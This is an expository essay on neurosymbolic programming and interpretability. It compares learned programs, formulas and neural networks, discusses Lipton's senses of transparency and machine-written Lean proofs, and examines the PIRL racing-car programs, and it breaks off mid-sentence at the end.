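# When programs and equations count as explanations: neurosymbolic programming and interpretability

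## Learning a program instead of a network

Neurosymbolic programming is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a function from data and represents it, wholly or partly, as a program instead of as the weights of a neural network. It lies between deep learning and program synthesis, an older field that develops software to write programs from a given specification. In *Neurosymbolic Programming*, Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues (2021) trace the idea back to the early 1990s, when some researchers compiled hand-written rules into neural networks and refined them with data, while others extracted rules from trained networks. According to their survey, programs can need less data than networks, their parts can be reused in other tasks, and software tools can check them for safety. The researchers also consider programs easier for people to interpret, though this depends on the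 reader as well as on the program.

### One data set, two models

If air resistance is ignored, a stone dropped from rest falls, for example, 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 metres in two and 44.1 metres in three. These measurements form a small data set, with the time t as input and the distance fallen, s, as output. The learner's task is to find a function that computes s from t.

A small neural network can do this. Suppose it has a single hidden layer of twelve units. Each unit multiplies the time by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise (a "ReLU" unit). The network's output is a weighted sum of the twelve results plus one more constant, which makes 37 adjustable numbers. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks of this kind on the curve x², which is the stone's curve without the factor 4.9, for values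 of x between −3 and 3. The fit was good, and the error fell from 0.399 with 5 training points to 0.052 with 150. But a ReLU network can only join straight segments, and the last segment continues past the last training point. Beyond x = 3, such a network roughly follows the line 6x − 9. For the stone, it would predict about 132 metres after six seconds, when the true figure is 176. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a general result of this sort for very wide two-layer ReLU networks. In their experiments, the outputs of ordinary networks also became almost perfectly straight lines soon after leaving the training range.

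The other model is the formula s = 4.9t². A reader can calculate the distance for any time by hand, see that doubling the time quadruples the distance, and rearrange the formula to find the time for a known distance. Anyone with school physics will recognise 4.9 as half of 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared. A person can also plot the network's answers for different times, or even multiply through its 37 numbers by hand, but none of those numbers has to correspond to gravity or to anything else about the stone.

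The formula has two separate advantages. It predicts well outside the data, and people can read it, which is the advantage that matters for interpretability. It predicts well there because its form happens to be right, and a formula of the wrong form would predict badly. A network can also have the right form. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolate quadratic curves well.

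### Programs, languages and neural parts

A program is a set of instructions, each with a defined meaning, that a computer can carry out to turn inputs into outputs. An equation such as s = 4.9t² is a simple kind of program that multiplies t by itself and then multiplies the result by 4.9. Researchers usually store an equation as an expression tree. The leaves of the tree are input variables or constants, and the internal nodes are operators (*DeSyR*, 2026). The tree for 4.9t² has five nodes. The top node is a multiplication, with 4.9 on one branch and a second multiplication on the other, and both branches of the second multiplication end in t.

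The operations allowed in the tree come from a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language built for one kind of task. The language's built-in operations are called primitives. A DSL for falling stones might contain only t, constants, addition and multiplication. Adding squaring as a primitive would shrink the tree for the same formula from five nodes to four, so a program's size depends partly on the language. More importantly, the language determines which functions a learner can express. If its only operations are addition and multiplication, no learned program will contain a cosine or a condition.

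Programs with conditions can describe things that are awkward to express in an ordinary equation. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of a learned program that labels moments in recordings of two mice as "sniffing" or not. They interpret the program as labeling a moment a sniff if the mice are close together or, when they are not, if their accelerations differ little. A program can also serve as a policy, a function that chooses an agent's action from what the agent has observed. The same survey shows short programs that control the accelerator of a simulated racing car.

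Many programs in this field also contain neural networks. Chaudhuri and colleagues define a symbolic component as a function that is written in symbolic code or has at least a symbolic specification, perhaps an incomplete one, of what it does. A neural component is a differentiable black-box function with adjustable parameters, typically more than the task requires, and no specification laid down beforehand. The definition also covers how parts fit together. In ordinary programming, two parts may join only if they meet certain requirements, for instance that one returns a number if the next takes a number as input. The layers of a neural network carry no such requirements. Joining parts under such requirements is called symbolic composition. A neurosymbolic program uses neural components together with symbolic components or symbolic compositions.

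In their example, a program detects a cat on top of a table. Neural components find the cat and the table in the image, and symbolic code checks that both are present and that the cat is on the table. A person can read that code without knowing how the network recognises a cat. The definition therefore specifies how a program is put together, but does not guarantee how much of it a person can understand.

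Strictly applied, it would also exclude 4.9t², which has no neural part. The survey avoids this by counting as neurosymbolic programming any work that either produces such programs or learns programs by combining neural and symbolic methods. In *Neurosymbolic Programming for Science*, Sun, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2022) describe a range from purely neural to purely symbolic models and treat both ends as special cases. Mättas, Järv and Tammet set a tighter boundary in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers the wider field up to mid-2026. They require symbolic structures with defined meanings whose operators take a direct part in training or inference, so a language model that only retrieves documents does not qualify.

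### Two ways to obtain a program

The direct way to learn a program is to search for one that fits the data. When the program is a formula, researchers call this symbolic regression. Sun and colleagues divide the work into finding the program's architecture (its discrete structure) and then optimising its parameters. For the stone, the architecture is "a constant times t times t" and the only parameter is 4.9.

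The basic search lists candidate forms, fits the constants in each, and keeps the best. For the stone it might try a constant, then a constant times t, then a constant times t². The constants must be fitted before the forms are compared because, as *Efficient Constant Optimization for Symbolic Regression with GPU-Accelerated Tree-Based Genetic Programming* (2026) points out, a promising structure can score badly if its constants are inaccurate. On the distances at zero, one, two and three seconds, the best straight line through the origin, 12.6t, has a total squared error of about 130. The correct form, a constant times t², has an error of about 1,490 if the constant is set to 1, so a search that skipped the fitting would reject it. With the constant fitted, its error is zero. Listing every form soon becomes impossible, since the number of possible trees grows combinatorially with their size,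 so practical tools search selectively. PySR, an open-source program that Cranmer (2023) presents in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, keeps populations of formulas and repeatedly alters them, simplifies them and refits their constants. Newer methods use large language models to propose candidates. According to *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026), current tools like PySR report the best formula found at each size, so someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula.

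The indirect way is distillation. It begins by training a neural network and then looks for a program that behaves like the network. Chaudhuri and colleagues write the second step as

e* = arg min Dist(e, f), with e drawn from L,

where f is the trained network, L is the set of programs in the language, and Dist measures how far a program e departs from the network. The detour is useful where direct search is too hard. Traditional program synthesis could not produce a controller straight from a complex racing simulator, but a network could learn to drive first, and imitating a driver is an easier problem than discovering how to drive. The two routes leave the reader with different things, however. A program found by direct search is the model. A distilled program is a second model made to resemble the first, and it may be perfectly readable without being a good account of the network.

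### Three senses of transparency

Real measurements do not always lead to anything as tidy as 4.9t². In an experiment reported by de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, sports balls fell from a bridge in Vancouver while a hand-held camera recorded them. Air resistance and measurement noise both pulled the data away from the textbook law. *Symbolic Physics Learner* (2022) applied a program search to these falls, with a language of the four arithmetic operations, exponentials, logarithms and hyperbolic cosines. It fitted each formula to the first two seconds and tested it on what followed. For the volleyball the search returned, with constants rounded,

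H = 48.07 − 3.78t²,

where H is the height in metres. A reader can see a constant acceleration of about 7.6 metres per second squared, less than gravity alone would give, as one would expect with air in the way. For the bowling ball it returned

H = 46.13 − 3.82t² − 0.28t³ + 0.0000414 × exp(20.74t²) × exp(−12.45t³).

This is the more accurate of the two on the later part of its fall, with a mean squared error of 0.003, compared with 0.111 for the volleyball. According to the paper, these are raw outputs that further simplification would shorten. Merging the two exponentials would help a little, but it would still be hard to say what 20.74 measures.

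Both are equations, so the word "symbolic" does not distinguish them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) offers more useful distinctions by splitting transparency into three senses.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The formula 4.9t² is easy to simulate, since finding the result for three seconds only requires multiplying 4.9 by 9. "Reasonable time" is partly subjective, and Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A large model can still take little work to step through for a given input. A decision tree may have thousands of nodes while any one prediction follows a single short path, and the same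 holds for a program with many conditions.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a node in a decision tree that stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The bowling-ball formula does poorly by this standard, even though anyone with a pocket calculator could simulate it. Even a part that looks meaningful can mislead when read on its own. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weakened immunity.

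Algorithmic transparency concerns the method that produced the model. For linear models, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Program search seldom offers such a guarantee, so a formula can be easy to read and still come from a procedure that would often have returned something else. In one test in *Symbolic Physics Learner*, the paper's method recovered the formula that generated the data, x⁴ − x³ + ½y² − y, in 28 of 100 independent runs. A standard evolutionary search never recovered it.

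The three terms are still used, but not always with the same meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) says symbolic regression aims at simulatability, which fits Lipton's sense of the word. But it applies "algorithmic transparency" to the path from a model's input to its output, while Lipton applied it to the learning algorithm.

Some writers skip these distinctions. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) states that "learnable models are interpretable if expressed as mathematical equations". The bowling ball example alone makes that hard to accept without qualification. Chaudhuri and colleagues more carefully say that neurosymbolic representations are commonly easier to interpret than networks. They treat the racing policies as interpretable on the conditions that each program is short and that its language is "assumed to be restricted enough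 to ensure interpretability".

The two conditions can conflict. In a later survey, *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri observes that even short programs can express complex computations if the language is sophisticated enough. This helps performance, but some of the complexity may be inside the primitives, where a reader of the program does not see it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that experts in a field may find neurosymbolic programs difficult to interpret, and Chaudhuri lists a precise evaluation of how different languages and constraints contribute to interpretability as future work. It is therefore still unclear how restricted a language must be for readers to understand what its programs do.

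## The argument that programs explain, and why symbolic form is not enough

Chaudhuri and colleagues rest the case for interpretability on a comparison with ordinary software. Neurosymbolic programs are modular and use symbolic primitives, so they resemble the code that people write more than deep networks do. Programmers read one another's code, find faults in it and change it, and they could presumably do the same with a program that a machine has learned. The survey makes the argument in two sentences. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

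1. Each primitive has a meaning that the reader already knows.
2. Fixed rules determine what a combination of primitives means, given the meanings of its parts.
3. The program is a finite text, and the reader can inspect all of it.
4. Therefore a reader can trace how the program reaches an output, predict its output for a new input, edit it to change its behaviour, and check whether it meets a requirement.

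### What each benefit depends on

To trace an output, a person needs only the rules of combination (premise 2) and the text of the steps that ran. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe this benefit in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* for systems that apply explicit rules to symbols supplied by a neural network. A user can see which symbols led to a prediction, correct a wrong one, and perhaps retrain the network to avoid repeating the mistake. The researchers add that such a trace is faithful only to the symbolic part of the computation. If the program that looks for a cat on a table fails because the network mistook a desk for a table, the trace will show the wrong symbol but not why the network produced it.

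Prediction is more demanding. To predict the output without running the program, a person has to do the calculation in their head or on paper, so the calculation must be short. Premise 3 is only that the text is finite, and a finite text can be ten million lines long.

Editing depends on known meanings (premise 1), because the editor has to find the right part to change. A biologist who thinks the mouse program labels too many moments as sniffing can lower the number that sets how near counts as close, because she knows it stands for a distance. Editing can work even when a program is too large to predict. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) uses decision trees in which each question concerns a single input and each leaf holds a linear formula. The paper counts such trees as decomposable at any size, provided people understand the inputs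 and outputs, but as simulatable only if they are not too deep. An engineer might therefore correct one leaf of a very large tree without knowing what the whole tree does.

If a language has exact rules, software can sometimes prove that a program meets a requirement for every possible input, without a person reading the program. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that verifying even simple properties of deep networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. For certain specialised neurosymbolic models, researchers have reduced the problem to analysing the compact symbolic components, which existing tools can do fairly easily. A person still has to understand the requirement because, as Marra and colleagues point out, a proof that a model satisfies a formal specification guarantees what the user wanted only if the specification captures it.

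### A neural network is already an equation

Premise 1 could mean that a reader knows what an operation such as multiplication does to numbers, or that the reader knows what the numbers represent in the world. Writing out a neural network in full makes the difference clear.

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, two ReLU units and one output, z. Suppose that training has left it with these nine numbers:

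h₁ = max(0, 2.43x − 2.52y + 0.08)

h₂ = max(0, −0.19x + 0.21y − 0.01)

z = 0.41h₁ + 4.9h₂ + 0.02

Here max(0, a) means the larger of zero and a, which is all that a ReLU unit computes. Putting the first two lines into the third gives a single equation:

z = 0.41 × max(0, 2.43x − 2.52y + 0.08) + 4.9 × max(0, −0.19x + 0.21y − 0.01) + 0.02.

This equation is the whole network, with nothing approximated. It contains only arithmetic and one simple comparison, combined by fixed rules, and it fits on a line or two. For x = 7 and y = 3, the first unit gives 9.53 and the second gives zero, so z is 0.41 × 9.53 + 0.02, or about 3.93. With the inputs swapped, the first unit gives zero, the second gives 0.89, and z is about 4.38.

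A reader can trace and predict any output in this way and still have no idea what the network is for. After a few more trials they might notice that z is roughly the gap between the two inputs, regardless of which is larger. A tidier network of the same shape computes the gap exactly:

z = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x) = |x − y|.

Someone who has seen this can estimate the output without working through the units. But the equation does not show whether the difference between 3.93 and 4.38 reflects something about the task or is an accident of training. Its numbers also mean little individually. Multiplying 2.43, −2.52 and 0.08 by ten and dividing 0.41 by ten leaves every output unchanged, so 2.43 cannot be a measurement of anything by itself.

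Larger networks are also equations, though longer than this one and with more kinds of operations. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion trainable numbers. At fifty numbers to a page, its equation would fill 3.5 billion pages. If symbolic form were enough to make something an explanation, every neural network's equation would already explain the network.

Some researchers build this objection into their definitions. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, excludes interpretations that are "only transparent as mathematical functions". Yang's example is a version of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, whose layers have mathematically defined roles such as compressing the set of tokens. Someone can know those roles and still not know what meaning the model assigns to its input. Yang asks for intermediate results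 that match concepts people have and that the rest of the computation depends on, so that changing one changes what follows. In the small network above, h₁ meets the second requirement, but it meets the first only after somebody has worked out that it is roughly a multiple of the amount by which x exceeds y.

### A large tree and a small network

A decision tree for the same function can be much harder to read than a network, even though trees have a reputation for being readable. Suppose x and y range from 0 to 10, and a tree must give |x − y| to within 0.05 everywhere. Its questions all have the form "is x less than 4.2?", and each leaf holds one number as the answer. Each leaf covers a rectangle of possible inputs, within which the true answer may vary by no more than 0.1. Away from the diagonal x = y, the rectangle's width and height must therefore add up to at most 0.1, so its area is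 at most 0.0025. The whole square has an area of 100, so the tree needs about 40,000 leaves, and some answers take at least sixteen questions. The tidy network gives the exact answer with nine numbers, three of which are zero.

These numbers illustrate Lipton's point about large trees and compact networks. People may disagree about how much calculation is reasonable, but he thought the limits of human cognition keep that disagreement within several orders of magnitude. A survey of the wider field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), also divides both families of model by simulatability. A simple system with too many rules fails its test, while a single perceptron, the most basic neural network, passes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable, and it also tests a method called GOSDT that produces provably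 minimal trees.

The big tree is easier to repair than the network. If its answer is wrong in one small patch, an engineer can change the number in that leaf without changing the output anywhere else, whereas changing a single weight of the network's first unit shifts the output over about half the square. A formula in each leaf, as in the docking trees, would also cut the number of leaves to a few hundred. The network is easier to understand, however, even though both are symbolic texts with exact rules.

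### Proofs that nobody has read through

In 2026 AI models began to write symbolic texts far larger than a tree of 40,000 leaves. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments that a computer can check.

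A Lean proof satisfies the premises better than most learned programs do. Each symbol has an exact definition, the rules of inference are fixed, and the text is public. One of the promised benefits, verification, came quickly. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which tests whether each step follows from logical axioms. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran several independent checkers and certified the proof as correct within a day.

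Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Mathematicians now know that the theorem is true, with about as much certainty as they have ever had about a long proof, but most could not say why.

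The code is hard to follow for reasons besides its length. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers who mapped the code found it spread over 175,188 files, only one of which contained any comments. The final argument took up 6.6% of the code, and the rest built the tools that the argument uses, many of them established theories that Lean's library had lacked. A reader who opened a file at random would probably have seen this groundwork rather than the argument. Deleting code that the final theorem never uses would have removed only about 8% of the total.

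Alpöge had expected the argument to be "massively simplified", according to the announcement reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions, again with Claude. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the compact version has about 76,000 lines and the one that favours readability has about 300,000. The longer version has a clearer structure, explanatory notes and navigation guides. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both, and at publication no mathematician had read the shortened proof through. Although the AI-written code was entirely symbolic and arranged for human readers, no mathematician had yet understood it as a whole.

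Formal text is long partly because it spells out steps that experts skip. The company Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005, into Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that some 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. People had understood and used those pages for years. The translation made the mathematics more certain but much harder for learners to read.

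A human account of the Riemann proof looks quite different from the Lean code. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the core argument in fifteen steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large, and these two requirements together lead to the bounds the theorem needs. The outline gives a mathematician some reason to expect the result, and that reason is hard to extract from any single stretch of Lean. But it is only an outline, and the full accounts in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on them, and they have not yet had a complete independent human review.

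Such accounts also have to describe the proof that the computer checked. After OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge had compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two did not match. Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A mathematician who studied the paper would have been following a different argument from the one the computer checked.

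### Solving a problem and understanding it

Such results have led mathematicians to say what they want from a proof besides correctness. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, the medallists write, the solution of a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, one of the signatories, as saying in March that people prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or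 a new connection between distant fields. The proof may well contain one of these, but nobody can learn what it is from a certificate of correctness.

Cohn (2026) writes in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that solutions by AI models may be correct and contain important new ideas, but are often cryptic and poorly motivated, with elaborate calculations and needless complications. He considers an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all", and thinks even a well-written one helps only after other people have actively worked through it and rebuilt the ideas for themselves. If he is right, premise 3 leaves out most of the work of understanding, because being able to inspect a text gives readers only the opportunity to understand it.

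In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that some human proofs are already too much for one person to understand. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is spread over thousands of pages and decades of work. Interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take "a village of mathematicians". This is a fair correction to the argument about programs, since a team could divide a program's text among its members. But the parts of the classification had human authors who could explain them to the others, and a team reading a text written by a model may have no such explanations to start from.

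### Knowing what a program computes and knowing why it works

A procedure of a few lines can be completely open to inspection and still puzzling, so length is not the only obstacle. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls playing with the differences between cubes when he was about eleven. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and those in turn by 6 and 6. By trial he found that repeated differences of the nth powers eventually settle at n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

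A program that does this needs only subtraction and repetition. Anyone can trace it, predict its output and check it by hand, but tracing it does not explain where the sixes come from. Algebra does explain it. The difference between (k + 1)³ and k³ is 3k² + 3k + 1, taking differences again gives 6k + 6, and a third round gives 6. Each round lowers the highest power by one and multiplies its coefficient by the old power, so the coefficient of k³, which is 1, is multiplied by 3, then 2, then 1, which gives 6.

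Someone who knows this can also say what would happen if things were different. Multiplying each cube by five would lead to 30, and using fourth powers would lead to 24 after four rounds. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) would never settle on a constant, because their differences are the same numbers again. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward made this ability the mark of explanation. On his account, an explanation shows how one thing depends on others, so that people can use it to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Woodward was writing about causes, where the changes are interventions in the world. Nobody can intervene on a number, so the arithmetic example shares only the pattern of his account.

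When applied to learned models, Woodward's test is stricter than it first appears. Any function gives an output for a different input, and a neural network does this as readily as a formula. The two differ when the question is about a change to the system being modeled. A reader can use s = 4.9t² alone to find how far a stone falls in four seconds. The formula makes it easy to replace 4.9 with about 0.81 to find how far the stone would fall on the Moon, but the reader has to know from physics that 4.9 reflects gravity on Earth.

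A readable model can also give wrong answers to such questions. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. In the data they did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it and the prediction would have failed. "Asthma lowers the risk" is a short, clear description of what the model does, but it is dangerously wrong as an explanation of pneumonia. The case is also a reason to prefer readable models, since a doctor who sees that statement may well object to it.

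Kathleen Creel draws a different distinction in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). A person can understand the algorithm a system follows, how its code carries out that algorithm, or what happened in a particular run on actual hardware and data, and can understand any one of these without the others. Anyone can inspect the nine-number network's code and every run, but they still have to discover the algorithm, "take the gap between the inputs".

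The formula that a program search found for the falling bowling ball can surprise a reader when it is run. It contains the product exp(20.74t²) × exp(−12.45t³). At six seconds, the first factor is too large for the standard 64-bit number format, so the computer records it as infinity. The second is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Infinity times zero has no defined value, so the program returns an error code instead of a height. Merging the two exponentials into one, which is mathematically equivalent, removes the fault. The error does no harm here because the ball would have landed long before six seconds, but even a reader who knew the formula by heart would not have foreseen it.

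In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording treat compactness as a condition of understanding, because a person can only hold so much in mind. They observe that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define and train a network that recognises objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. People can therefore understand the learning procedure far more easily than the trained network. Knowing the procedure is useful, but it does not explain why the network mistook a particular desk for a table, since much of what the network relies on came from the training images. The two versions of the Riemann proof also suggest that the shortest text on a subject need not be the clearest.

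### The defenders' reply

Advocates of neurosymbolic programming can answer that their claim was always about short programs in languages chosen for the purpose, so a tree with 40,000 leaves or a proof of 17 million lines is not a counterexample. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that neurosymbolic programming "can provide a means for interpretable learning", especially when the learning method favours structurally simpler models. Marra and colleagues say that neurosymbolic models are typically interpretable by design when the symbolic reasoning has bounded complexity and the neural and symbolic parts attach the same meanings to their symbols.

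The reply is sound, but it makes the argument depend on length and vocabulary rather than symbolic form. A very small network can then count as readable for the same reasons as a small program. Symbolic form still helps to produce something readable. If the designer of a language adds the gap between two numbers as a primitive, the nine-number network shrinks to |x − y|, which a reader can understand at a glance. Exact rules also let people shorten a text and prove that nothing has been lost. The Riemann proof was cut from 17 million lines to 76,000, and checkers confirmed that the shorter version establishes the same results. By contrast, rounding the small network's weights until they match |x − y| changes its outputs, and somebody has to judge whether the change matters.

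The narrower claim is also harder to test, because when people cannot follow a program, an advocate can always say afterwards that it was too long or that its language was badly chosen. To rule that out, researchers would have to fix the language and the maximum length before anyone tries to read the programs.

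## Restricting the language: what a program may say and what can be proved about it

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) chose a language and then searched for a program in it that could drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Their method, PIRL, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually finds a policy that earns more of it. Most such policies are neural networks, but a PIRL policy must be a program in a small language, which whoever sets up the task can narrow further.

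### A language for driving

The car has 29 sensors, which report such things as its position across the track and its engine speed. A program receives the history of their readings and returns an action. Slightly simplified, the grammar of the language fits on one line:

E ::= c | x | ⊕(E₁, …, Eₖ) | peek(x, i) | fold(f, x)

The bars separate the forms that an expression E can take: a constant c, a variable x, or a basic operator ⊕, such as addition or a comparison, applied to smaller expressions. The operation peek(x, i) picks out one reading from a history x, and peek(x, −1) picks out the latest. The operation fold(f, x) combines the readings in a history one at a time with a function f, so if f is addition, the result is their sum. A type system rejects meaningless requests, such as one for the eleventh reading in a history of ten.

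Even this small language contains too many programs to search. In twelve hours of searching, Verma and colleagues found no program that could finish a lap. They therefore added a sketch, a narrower grammar that fixes the general form of a program. Their sketch allows only PID controllers and conditions for switching between them.

A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller is a standard engineering device that keeps a measured quantity near a target, as cruise control does with a car's speed. It works from the error, which is the target minus the current reading. The controller adds up three corrections, one proportional to the present error, one to the sum of recent errors (the integral), and one to the latest change in the error (the derivative). In the sketch, with ε for the target and h for a sensor's history, they become

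P ::= peek(ε − h, −1)

I ::= fold(+, ε − h)

D ::= peek(h, −2) − peek(h, −1)

C ::= c₁ × P + c₂ × I + c₃ × D

E ::= C | if B then E₁ else E₂

The condition B compares a weighted sum of the latest readings with zero, or joins several such comparisons with "and" or "or". In the racing experiments, the fold covers only the last five readings. A program of this form cannot multiply two readings together or use information from the previous bend.

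### The search and the program it found

The search method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), needs a neural network that has already learned to drive. While the network drives a lap, NDPS records the sensor readings and the network's actions. It then lists program templates that fit the sketch, shortest first, and chooses constants that bring each template's outputs close to the network's. It runs the closest matches on the track and keeps the program with the highest reward.

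That program drives a lap of its own. It may get into situations that the network never met, such as heading for a wall, so the search runs the network on the new readings and adds its answers to the record. It then looks among programs of similar structure for the one that minimises

Σ ‖e(h) − f(h)‖,

where e is the program, f is the network, and the sum runs over all recorded histories h. The cycle repeats until the reward stops rising. Without the added situations, the search produced no program that could finish a lap. Without the network, it found a slow one for the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, and none for the harder track, Aalborg.

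On Aalborg the search returned this program for the accelerator, rewritten here in ordinary notation:

if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001

then 3.97 × (0.44 − RPM) + 0.01 × (sum of 0.44 − RPM over five readings) + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)

else the same formula with 0.40 in place of 0.44.

TrackPos is the car's distance from the middle of the track and RPM is its engine speed, both on a scale that the simulator sets. Suppose the engine speed has been 0.42 for the last five readings and TrackPos is 0.0005, which is inside the band. The proportional term is 3.97 × 0.02, or 0.079. The integral term is 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.001. The derivative term is zero because nothing has changed, so the output is 0.080. If TrackPos is 0.2 instead, the target drops from 0.44 to 0.40, the proportional and integral terms change sign, and the output is −0.080. The program seems to target a slightly higher engine speed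 when the car is in the middle of the track.

This reading is correct but incomplete. Suppose the car is still centred, but the engine speed was 0.41 for four readings and has just risen to 0.42. The derivative term is now 48.79 × (−0.01), or −0.488, and the output is −0.407. A rise of only 0.002 in one time step would make the output negative. From moment to moment, the program mostly resists changes in engine speed, and the car's position has a smaller effect. A reader can discover this by working through examples, but is unlikely to see it at a glance.

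It is also hard to tell from the program's text how much the condition matters. Verma and colleagues take TrackPos to range from −1 to 1, so the band covers a thousandth of the range and the car may cross it in an instant. When they removed conditions from the sketch, the resulting program was 0.04 seconds slower per lap on CG-Speedway-1 and about six seconds slower on Aalborg. The accelerator program for CG-Speedway-1 has higher targets, 0.64 and 0.60, as one might expect on an easier track. But its integral coefficient is 5.02 instead of 0.01, and nothing in the program explains why.

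Verma and colleagues say that the language and the sketch characterise what they consider interpretable, so any program that fits the sketch counts as interpretable before anyone has read it. They add that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments", and they ran no tests with readers. They offer the printed programs, which are compact, as evidence.

### The program against the network

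The experiments measured driving instead. The program drove more slowly and more smoothly than the network, and it finished four tracks on which the network crashed.

| Measure | Neural network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 |
| Lap time, Aalborg | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 |
| Spread of steering actions, CG-Speedway-1 | 0.598 | 0.131 |
| Spread of steering actions, Aalborg | 0.901 | 0.248 |
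| CG track 2, after training on CG-Speedway-1 | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
| E-Road, after training on CG-Speedway-1 | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
| Alpine 2, after training on Aalborg | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
| Ruudskogen, after training on Aalborg | crashed at 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the steering actions over a race, so a lower figure means smoother steering. The program also performed better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors it relies on each had a 50% chance of returning nothing, it covered 1,477 metres of Aalborg before crashing, compared with 71 for the network.

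Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program finished new tracks because it drove slowly, rather than because its language was restricted. They trained new networks with a reward that put half as much weight on forward speed. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track, but 76% of those 13 also finished CG track 2 and 69% finished E-Road. Only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, but all four also finished both of the unseen tracks they were tested on. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would fail on new tracks too if the search had optimised them better for the training tracks.

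A follow-up, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called PROPEL that no longer imitates one fixed network. PROPEL starts from a simple hand-written controller and adds a small neural correction. It trains the correction by ordinary reinforcement learning, searches for a program that imitates the sum of the two, and repeats the process with that program. One accelerator program that it found was

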